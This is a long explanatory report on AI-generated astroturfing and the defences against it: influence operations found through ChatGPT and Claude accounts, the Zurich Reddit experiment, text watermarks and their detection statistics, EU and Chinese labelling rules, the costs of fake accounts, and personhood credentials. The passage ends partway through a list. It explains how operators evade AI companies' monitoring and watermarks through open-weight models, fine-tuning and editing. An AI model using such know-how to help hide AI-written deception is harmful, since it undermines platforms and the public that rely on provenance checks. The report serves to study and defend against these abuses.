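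A platform that exposes 200 fake opponents of data centres without saying how few people saw them can leave the impression that the real opponents are fake too. In an early August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said he had decided to halt construction in the state after listening to constituents, and that the decision had nothing to do with China. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Musk's companies also depend on data centres.

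### What AI companies see

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) had already included some of the posts in X's announcement. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) Linvill considers the two campaigns clearly connected. OpenAI had found the material through the ChatGPT accounts used to write it.

AI companies can see prompts that social networks can't. OpenAI saw someone ask in Simplified Chinese for an English comment that would appear to come from an American worried about the electricity bill. This person connected through a VPN, a service that hides its user's location. The operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, also used ChatGPT for much of their office work. They asked it to write code to automate logins on several social networks, help format lists of usernames, and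 edit internal reports on how to keep their Facebook accounts from looking connected.

When one ChatGPT account requests comments in many different voices, that is stronger evidence of a single operator than anything in the posts, however well they are written. A real customer might ask ChatGPT to polish one review, but would have no reason to request fifty from different customers. In a second campaign, a user asked for large batches of short, colloquial comments and described the accounts under their control as a "water army", a Chinese term for people or accounts that flood a site with comments.

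The second network also targeted OpenAI. Some X accounts that interacted with the network falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data and that they had suffered as a result. None of those posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on public evidence, such as the accounts' recent creation dates and their reposts of the same accounts. It thought these accounts and the network were probably part of one operation. OpenAI had little more evidence than an outside researcher would have had, and it was judging criticism of itself.

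AI companies often use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an influence operation has spread. Category One means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading beyond the operation. Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

| Operation | Company | What the company saw | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs, 2026 | OpenAI | comments, cartoons, work reports | Category One; most posts had little or no engagement |
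| "International Burke Institute", Russia, 2026 | OpenAI | comments for five platforms | low Category Three |
| "Stop News", 2025 | OpenAI | material for X, YouTube and TikTok, including videos with an AI newsreader | 172 followers on X; 255,000 YouTube views, but no sign of wider influence |
| Influence-for-hire service, 2025 | Anthropic | over 100 personas on X and Facebook | contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; no viral posts |

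In the case Anthropic published in April 2025, the operators used its model Claude to write and, unusually, to decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post. Platforms look for this kind of behaviour, so an operator who leaves these decisions to a model may be able to make the accounts act less alike. The study by Orlando and colleagues suggests the accounts could also act more alike, since its simulated operators overlapped heavily without any detailed instructions.

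OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a case connected with the pro-Russian channel Rybar, in which accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world posted batches of short comments generated by ChatGPT. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that AI was not the decisive factor in how many views a post got.

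### One Russian campaign from two sides

The invented think tank in Meta's list, the International Burke Institute, claimed to be an Israeli academic institution. It published an index of countries' actual independence, which supported the operators' argument that some countries were losing sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union. The operators also posted papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

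| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it could count | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts | a cluster of ChatGPT accounts |
| Where the material went | Facebook and Instagram, with traces on four other services | comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn |
| Audience | about 200 followers on each of its two platforms | few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |

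Judged by Facebook alone, the campaign looked like a failure. OpenAI could see the operators writing for five platforms, and Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports the larger Telegram following. Neither Meta nor OpenAI could have seen the whole campaign from its own data. Social networks can also give AI companies leads. In late 2025, Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network aimed at Africa, and OpenAI then found and removed the operators' ChatGPT accounts.

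Meta's figures don't show its recall, the share of campaigns on its platforms that it finds, but comparing its list with an AI company's could give an estimate. Suppose that Meta found 12 campaigns, an AI company independently found 10 that were active on Meta's platforms, and 4 were on both lists. Meta would have caught 4 of the AI company's 10, so its recall would be about 40 per cent and the total about 12/0.4, or 30 campaigns. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both companies tend to catch the same careless operators, the true total is higher than the estimate. The companies would also have to compare lists before passing each other tips, and neither has published such a comparison.

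### Why openly released models escape this view

An AI company can see an operator generating text only when the operator uses its service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer sees no prompts and has no account to ban. Many researchers used such models, including Qwen and Llama, to write the fakes they tested detectors on, and an operator can do the same. Open models are also easy to fine-tune, and fine-tuning defeated many text detectors.

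The Chinese operators used an American service to complain about American AI, although the wider Chinese strategy for such operations that OpenAI described in February emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. AI companies' threat reports may therefore over-represent operators who were less careful, or who accepted the risk of detection to use the strongest models.

Investigators can still use other evidence to find an operator who runs everything privately. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized web domains behind a Russian bot farm on X that used a "bespoke AI system". The case depended on a search warrant and on cooperation with agencies in Canada and the Netherlands. X then suspended the remaining accounts named in the court documents. Police can trace domains and servers when no AI company has a log, but only for a few campaigns.

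### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta". The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned more than a hundred deltas. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts to tailor the reply.

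The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, after collecting the data. The moderators informed the forum's members on 26 April. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the accounts, but this did not stop the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

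The accounts in the experiment argued against whatever the other person believed, whereas a typical astroturfing campaign supports a common cause. This also made them hard to find with the methods in this field. The accounts numbered at least 13 and averaged little more than one comment a day each. They shared no link, slogan or product, and strangers have good reason to reply to the same posts on a forum for arguments. Volunteer moderators also could not see the devices or network addresses behind the accounts.

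A campaign promoting a message would leave more traces, so the Zurich case doesn't show that every operator could go undetected for four months. The researchers also read the comments before posting them, which most operators with thousands of posts would not do. But the case is one of the few in which the people running the accounts revealed what they had done. If they had run a real campaign and kept quiet, the forum might never have appeared in anyone's enforcement figures.

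### Who can check the records

DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations from 2019 to 2024. The platforms decided what to remove, and Stanford's researchers examined the posts afterwards. The platforms could see network addresses and logins, and the researchers could follow the same people across several sites.

The researchers did not always agree with the platform. In Stanford's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China*, they concluded that one set of accounts was better described as four or five separate groups, connected only by common hashtags, mentions of the same public figures and similar rule-breaking. Nobody can make a similar correction for X's 200,000 accounts without access to them.

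A list of names can help researchers find a network's accounts on other platforms. After Meta attributed a network to China, Stanford's researchers looked for the same people elsewhere and found twelve accounts on X. In September and October 2023, these accounts had posted almost identical complaints that President Biden was thinking of lifting tariffs on China. The posts had attracted very little attention and were still up in late January 2024, according to Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*.

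Much of this arrangement has since ended. The Stanford observatory wound down in 2024, and the US government has dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta told reporters in 2024 that cooperation between researchers and platforms "seems to have ground to a halt", Press Herald reported. Meta also closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook, in August 2024.

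Meta still shares more data than X. It publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, and approved researchers can study those networks' formerly public posts in an archive. This lets outsiders check whether a removed network was really coordinated, but finding networks that Meta missed would require access to ordinary posts.

Researchers can still find campaigns on X without the platform's help. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real users with conservative political messages. More recently, having lost cheap access to full posts, they have relied on post counts. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), they describe tracking 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from a Russian campaign.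 One story claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts that contained both words.

Each story made up, on average, about 8 per cent of posts on X about Zelensky in the week after it appeared. Most of the operations in the companies' reports had far less effect. But the Russians spread the stories through paid influencers and then through real people who believed them, so the figure measures how far a rumour spread, not how many fake accounts took part. The method also needs a story with distinctive words, so it could not have measured a campaign that added more voices to an existing complaint about electricity prices.

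European law gives outsiders firmer rights. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo yearly independent audits. Platforms must also report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for data that the largest platforms do not publish. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to non-public data applies to research on risks within the EU, so it could help someone study Doppelganger's advertisements in France and Germany but might not extend to 200 accounts that complained about American electricity bills.

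## Marking text at its source

OpenAI could recognise the Chinese operators' complaints about electricity bills because it saw the prompts behind them, but a website that receives such a comment has only the text. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's software adds to the text as the model writes it, so the pattern remains when someone pastes the text elsewhere. Several large AI companies now add one, mainly because European law requires it.

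### Counting favoured words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple scheme:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest. The split changes from one token to the next, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens.
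3. The model picks a token as usual.

The watermark's small push can decide between "quickly" and "fast" after "This kettle boils water very", because either word fits. It changes nothing after "Barack", where the next word is almost certainly "Obama", so predictable text carries little of the watermark.

A detector with the key rebuilds the splits and counts the favoured tokens, without running the model. If the text has T tokens, G of them favoured, and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary, the score is:

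z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected from a writer without the key. Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, the model picks a favoured word 75 per cent of the time, and each word is one token.

| Length of text | Favoured words by chance | Favoured words in marked text | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 15 | 22.5 | 2.7 |
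| 64 words | 32 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 200 words | 100 | 150 | 7.1 |

Only about one in 30,000 unmarked texts scores above 4, so 4 is a suitably cautious threshold. A marked text of 200 words passes it easily. A marked review of 30 words, the average length in Meng and colleagues' Amazon sample, needs at least 26 favoured words to pass, and about one in ten has that many. Most short marked reviews therefore go undetected even if nobody has altered the watermark. Requiring only 22 favoured words would catch about two-thirds of marked 30-word reviews, but it would also flag about 8,000 of every million unmarked ones.

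Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 per cent of 200-token passages at the threshold of 4. The misses were mainly predictable passages.

A site with the key could also count favoured words across several reviews. If half of a kettle's 20 newest reviews came from a marked model, their 600 words would contain about 375 favoured ones instead of the expected 300, for a z of 6.1. The site would have to count each repeated phrase only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend within a single text. Otherwise, if "works as described" happened to consist of favoured words, every honest customer who wrote it would raise the score.

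### Google's SynthID-Text

Google's watermark chooses tokens by a knockout tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. In a three-round version, the model first draws eight candidates for the next token in the ordinary way, so a likely token may appear several times. A function that depends on the key and the four preceding tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates are compared in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Each later round uses a different function, and the last candidate left becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

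The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. The average should be about a half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text. Averaged over the random scores, each token keeps the probability the model gave it, because every candidate is drawn from the model's own probabilities and every match has two contestants. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme instead makes some tokens more likely than the model would.

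Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and comparing users' ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, neither of which was statistically significant. Google ran the trial itself and reported only totals, but Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) provide some outside support. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, they applied the open-source version of the watermark to two open models and found that it affected prose no more than a change of random seed did.

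The Gemini trial is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but it did not test how often the detector finds it. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on smaller open models and found that, as in other schemes, it depends on the text's length and predictability. Their detector can also leave uncertain texts unclassified, as it presumably would most 30-word reviews.

### Which companies mark text and who can check

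Google has watermarked Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text, which *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region, and has since added it to many older models.

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but held it back. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included the number of people that even a low false positive rate would affect and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a scheme called textGrain. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reports that OpenAI would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU first. Developers who use its models through the API can opt in anywhere. Astroturfing operators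 are unlikely to do so, which leaves a large gap outside Europe for now.

Review sites also need access to a detector for each company's watermark, because each company has its own key and a detector for Claude's watermark can't detect Gemini's. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Review sites and social networks are not among the examples, though Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI is also giving access to researchers first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

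Puccetti's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, proposes a central verifier that would send a text to every participating company's detector. This would make checking practical for a site with millions of reviews, if the companies agreed to take part and could handle the volume.

### How editing weakens a watermark

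Editing removes evidence of a watermark because each word's score depends on the words just before it, so a single change can spoil several scores. In the available results, watermarks survive light editing better than a complete rewrite, but "light" covers a wide range. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures. At a false positive target of 1 per cent, the detector caught about 80 per cent of 200-token passages, but only 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed.

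This may be partly because textGrain limits how strongly the watermark influences word choice, to keep the model from repeating itself. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) concludes that this design makes detection harder. The paper's passages were also fairly short, and a longer text would retain more evidence after the same share of edits.

An operator who adjusts each review to fit its supposed author could weaken a watermark without meaning to. Spammers who paste the output unread would leave the watermark intact, but Alethea's PromptPasta case suggests that they often give themselves away in other ways too.

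### False alarms from a fixed key

Unlike ordinary text detectors, watermark detectors are meant to have a mathematically guaranteed false positive rate. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that this guarantee often fails in practice. For most schemes, it holds only on average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key for everything. Suppose that nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 per cent of it. The average is the advertised 1 per cent, but a company with the bad key wrongly flags ten times as many texts as it expects.

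Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys on several kinds of text. Their reconstruction of textGrain averaged close to the advertised 1 per cent, but some keys went well above it. The researchers believe SynthID-Text's deployed detector sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, which works only if later texts resemble the sample. On Python code, every key exceeded the advertised rate.

Computer code is very different from product reviews, so these results don't give the error rate for reviews. But they do mean that a site should measure that rate on its own human-written posts before relying on anyone's stated figure.

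For schemes whose guarantee holds on average, Dao and colleagues offer a simple correction. To stay within 1 per cent overall, a company could allow a 0.5 per cent chance of having picked a bad key and a 0.5 per cent false positive rate for the rest. It would flag a text only if the p-value were below the product of the two, 0.0025 per cent, or one in 40,000. In the favoured-word scheme, that is a z of about 4.1, close to the threshold of 4. The correction does not work for detectors that set their threshold from a sample, as SynthID's apparently does.

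### A watermark as evidence of astroturfing

Even a perfect watermark would show only that someone used a particular AI model. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Correcting the grammar in a customer's review leaves little trace because most of the words remain the customer's, but a translation of an honest review carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word.

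The watermark also doesn't show whether the same customer generated two reviews. Anthropic says it contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could trace texts by giving each customer a separate key, and that nobody outside the company could tell if it did. Such keys would be far more useful against astroturfing, since fifty reviews with one customer's key would point to one operator. But they would also make everyone else's AI-assisted writing traceable, including that of whistleblowers and dissidents.

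Operators who run openly released models can avoid watermarks. SynthID-Text and textGrain add their marks while the software picks words, and someone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software. Puccetti recommends building a mark into an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. GaussMark does this by adding a small amount of secret random noise to some of the weights. But developers would have to mark each model before releasing it, and models already in circulation would remain unmarked. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so operators who fine-tune their models, who are the most likely to fool ordinary text detectors, might weaken this kind of mark as well.

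Watermarks can also mislead investigators. Puccetti warns that if a watermark survives editing, someone can change what a text says without removing the provider's mark.

### Records kept by the AI company

An AI company could keep a copy of everything its models write and compare suspicious texts with the collection, instead of marking the text. This would leave the model's word choice alone. It could also recognise a distinctive 30-word review, which would be too short for a watermark. An early commentary on the European code of practice, published on the legal news site Mondaq, describes such logging as an option where other marks are unreliable, as they can be for text.

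Searching a large record can produce many false matches. If the record holds a billion texts and an unrelated review has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching each of them, every honest review will produce one false match on average. To avoid this, the company would have to require a much closer match, which rewording a generated review could prevent. A short, generic review such as "Great kettle, works as described" would match something in any large record, whoever wrote it.

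Dathathri and colleagues add that the approach needs coordination between companies and raises privacy concerns, because each company has to store every interaction, including medical questions and private letters. A company could store only hashes of the texts, but then changing one word would prevent a match.

Unlike a watermark that is the same for every customer, a record can show which account requested a text. If a site sent an AI company fifty suspicious reviews, the company could check whether they all came from one customer. The company would need a lawful reason to keep the records and to answer the site's question, and it would have no record of text from open models.

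### Signed metadata and the comment box

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching a signed note to a file. The note can record which tool made the file and when. It is very hard to forge because a cryptographic signature lets anyone check who issued it. Anthropic attaches these notes, called Content Credentials, to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images, and OpenAI attaches them to images from ChatGPT.

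Signed metadata is attached to the file, so it stays behind when someone copies a paragraph into a comment box. Puccetti likewise finds that, for text in general, signed metadata is fully reliable but easy to remove and possible only in richer formats. It could still help with photographs that customers attach to reviews, if the site reads the metadata before processing the image, though a screenshot or a change of format can remove it.

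### The European duty to mark text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has two separate duties that bear on text.

| Who | Duty | Exceptions for text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that provide generative AI systems | Mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-generated | Very short text; assistance such as standard editing |
| People and organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell readers that AI generated or altered it | Text that a person has genuinely reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

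Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The code of practice is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs it. By 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI were not on the list. Signatories commit to adding marks and providing ways to detect them.

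The exception for very short text matters most for reviews. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, put the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A 30-word review is a fifth of that length. If an operator asks for fifty reviews in one response, the response is long enough to need marking, but each review is too short to check alone once it is posted.

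The exception for assistance could cover an honest customer who uses a chatbot to correct their spelling, but Puccetti notes that the Act does not define an assistive purpose. The second duty does little against astroturfing, because a fake kettle review hardly concerns a matter of public interest, and an operator who fakes three hundred objections to a road will not label them as AI-generated.

### Rules in China and California

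China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on generated text that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata. The measures also forbid malicious removal of the labels, but an operator who copies only the text of a generated review into a comment box omits both labels.

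California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

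## Verifying the person or the purchase

A watermark proves little about a 30-word review, and an operator who runs an open model can avoid adding one. A site can instead ask for evidence that a real customer, or at least a distinct person, is behind the account. Better writing doesn't help an operator supply that evidence. The check should pass an honest buyer who polished a review with a chatbot and fail a paid writer who posts under fifty names.

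| Proof | What it establishes | What an operator needs for fifty names |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Someone can read messages sent to that number | Fifty throwaway numbers |
| Payment card | Someone holds a working card number | Fifty virtual cards |
| Purchase | Someone paid for the product | Fifty orders, which the seller can refund |
| Government identity document | A face matches a document | Fifty documents, genuine or forged |
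| Personhood credential | An issuer has enrolled this person only once | Fifty people, or somewhat fewer if there are several issuers |

### Phone numbers and payment cards

Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that phone numbers and email addresses are not scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. They see similar problems with payment cards, since operators can obtain virtual ones. A paid subscription costs an operator more, but it shuts out poorer users and does little to stop a very profitable campaign.

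Sellers of phone verification codes run banks of SIM cards, receive the code and pass it on to the customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index of the daily price of a code in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States. Worldwide, a code for X cost $0.10 on average and one for Amazon $0.12. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial".

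When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large provider worked 21 per cent of the time and codes from another worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. A number from a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

A verification code cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, and the Japanese price was about 19 times the American one. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Telephone regulation may therefore do more to raise the price of a fake account than anything the platforms do. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

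### Purchases and invitations

A shop can match each review of a product it sells with an order. A matching order is much stronger evidence than a phone number, and Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now vulnerable to automated fraud. A site that doesn't handle the sale has to rely on the business for that information. This reliance weakened Trustpilot's "verified" label, and also its invitations, since businesses could choose whom to invite.

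Purchase checks probably protect better against fake complaints from rivals than against fake praise from sellers. A kettle maker that refunds fifty buyers of its own kettle has already received most of that money from the sales. A rival that wants fifty verified complaints has to buy fifty of the maker's kettles, and can recover the money only by sending them back, which leaves a suspicious run of returns.

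An opinion about a new road involves no purchase to verify, so a site or government agency that wants to know whether three hundred objections come from three hundred people has to verify the people who sent them.

### Identity documents

A site can check that a user is a real person by asking for a driving licence and a selfie. Adler and colleagues object that this reveals who the person is, when the site only needs to know that there is a person. They also say the check is becoming less reliable, because AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a licence, and operators can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports.

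### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that shows a site that its holder is a real and distinct person, and nothing else. They build on research into anonymous credentials that goes back to the 1980s. A typical system would work like this:

1. The issuer, which might be a government or a private body, checks that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. Some part of the check has to lead back to the physical world, such as a visit in person or a passport that required one.
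2. The person's phone stores the credential, which contains a secret that the issuer has vouched for. The issuer keeps as little information as it can about the holder.
3. When a site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself.
4. The phone also sends a pseudonym for that site. One way to make it is to hash the secret together with the site's name. The same credential then always gives the same pseudonym on one site and an unrelated one everywhere else, so the site can count how many accounts each credential has opened.
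5. The credential expires after a time, or the issuer asks the holder to prove their identity again, so that a stolen or sold credential eventually stops working.

A review site could therefore see that two accounts use the same credential, but not whose credential it is. It could not link those accounts to the person's accounts on other sites, even if it combined its records with the issuer's.

The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or to break the cryptography. The first assumption seems safe for now. The second depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and issuers would have to replace the cryptography if somebody found an efficient way to solve them.

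Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would hold too much power. But having several issuers loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can hold four accounts, and an operator needs 13 people to open fifty. That is still much better than a phone check, where one person can open all fifty.

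Under such a limit, the college student who apparently filed millions of comments in the net-neutrality docket could have filed only a handful, and the real supporters who signed an identical form letter could each still have filed theirs.

### What companies have deployed

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, which have a unique pattern. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, explains that the system encrypts the result so that the company can't read it, and that it keeps no central database. Users later confirm their identity with an app and their phone's camera.

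About 17.9 million people had signed up with World by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, too few for an American review site or agency to require the credential. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company has since laid off staff and will concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

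Most of its customers want it for problems other than astroturfing. Zoom plans to show a badge beside verified people on video calls, Tinder uses the system to show that a real person is behind a profile, and financial firms are adopting it against impersonation. Success in these uses would be little evidence that it can stop a campaign of fifty reviews, because a review site needs to know not only that each profile is genuine but also that fifty profiles belong to fifty people.

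Since March 2026, Reddit has used a lighter check, asking accounts that show signs of automation to prove that a human controls them. It may restrict those that fail. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the check currently uses Face ID or a passkey, which lets a user log in by unlocking their own device. Reddit is also considering World ID. Reddit still allows people to post text that AI wrote.

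A passkey doesn't show that two accounts belong to different people. Reddit acknowledged in its announcement that passkeys give "no proof of individuality", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person could probably unlock a device for fifty accounts in an afternoon. Reddit also checks only accounts it already suspects, so a campaign that behaves normally is never checked. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) calculates that an operator can spend about 40 cents on upvotes, at two cents each, to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

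X now displays the country an account comes from. This could expose a foreign operator posing as a local citizen, but the University of Cambridge says many vendors in its study sell ways around such labels. A false nationality also seems cheap, since an American phone code costs only 18 cents more than a Russian one. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts already reveal a country through their phone numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of a fake account rose by 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The researchers attribute this to operators buying local numbers. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can easily post about another's election.

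### What a fake review costs

Suppose a fake review is worth V to a seller, and an account that passes the site's checks costs C and survives long enough to post k reviews. The campaign pays while

V > C/k

If fifty reviews would sell 200 more kettles at a profit of $8 each, they are worth $1,600 together, and V is $32.

A purchase check adds a cost, P, that the seller pays for every review, however long the account lasts. The condition becomes V > C/k + P. Suppose the kettle sells for $30, the site takes 15 per cent, and the kettle costs $8 to make and deliver. The seller receives $25.50 but refunds the buyer $30, losing $4.50. The seller also loses the $8 kettle and pays a recruiting agent $4.42, the average commission that Oak and Shafiq found. P is then $16.92.

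The table assumes that each account posts only one review, which is the worst case for the operator.

| What the operator buys | Cost per review | Cost of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on social media, in bulk (2022) | about €0.05 | €2.50 |
| American phone code | $0.26 | $13 |
| The same, if only 21% work and the seller charges for failures | $1.24 | $62 |
| Japanese phone code | $4.93 | $247 |
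| Finished review from a broker, at the lowest prices Which? found (2022) | £4 | £200 |
| Real buyer with a refund | $16.92 | $846 |

The phone codes cover only registration, so an account with a convincing history would cost more. Even so, every cost in the table is below $32, and none of these checks would stop this campaign. The refunded purchases would cut its profit from nearly $1,600 to about $750, and they would stop a seller who expected only $10 from each review.

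Requiring a purchase also shrinks the share of the operator's costs that a language model saves. Suppose a hired writer charges $1 a review and using a model costs almost nothing. Where the site asks only for an American phone code, the model cuts the cost of a review by 79 per cent, from $1.26 to $0.26. Where the site requires a purchase, the model cuts it by 6 per cent, from $17.92 to $16.92.

The cost of faking a verified purchase depends heavily on what the seller sells. For a cheap phone case, it would be little more than the agent's commission. A hotel with empty rooms could give a friend a verified stay for roughly the booking site's fee and the cost of cleaning.

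Detection still matters because it reduces k, the number of reviews each verification supports. A Japanese phone code costs 49 cents a review if it supports ten reviews and $4.93 if it supports only one. A personhood credential would make removal more effective because the site could refuse new accounts from the same credential, so the operator would have to find another person instead of another phone number.

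Raising the price of accounts is less likely to deter political operators. Three hundred accounts with Japanese phone codes would cost about $1,500, which is very little to a government or an industry that wants to stop a road from being built.

### Rented credentials and refunded buyers

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is now using the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites let people use a credential without limit. Workers there would verify one account after another and hand each to software, much as people already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each.

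A limit of one account per credential makes buying access harder, because each worker can sell access to a given site only once. But some of the people who join Facebook groups to review products in exchange for refunds would presumably lend a credential too, since it is less trouble. If a site accepts credentials from any country, buyers can go to whoever in the world will sell for the least. The site could also ask for proof of country, which Adler and colleagues' design allows as a separate credential, but its users would then reveal more about themselves.

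If issuers make it easy for victims to cancel and replace a stolen credential, thieves gain little from stealing it, but dishonest people also get a way to collect a second one. Sites also have to trust the issuer, since a corrupt one could create credentials for people who do not exist.

Refunded buyers are a greater problem for review sites because they can pass every check in the first table without faking anything. Proof of identity or purchase cannot show that the seller gave the money back. A limit of one account per person would help only slightly, by forcing agents to recruit more people once their regular reviewers had written suspiciously many reviews.

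### Cyborg propaganda

In the refund trade, a seller pays for each opinion. A political campaign may have volunteers who already agree with it and will lend their accounts for nothing. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified people post messages that AI has written from one central instruction. They describe it as a loop:

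1. An organiser, possibly with the help of software that monitors social media, decides on a message, such as opposition to a tax bill.
2. A language model turns the message into thousands of different posts, each adapted to one volunteer's background and usual style.
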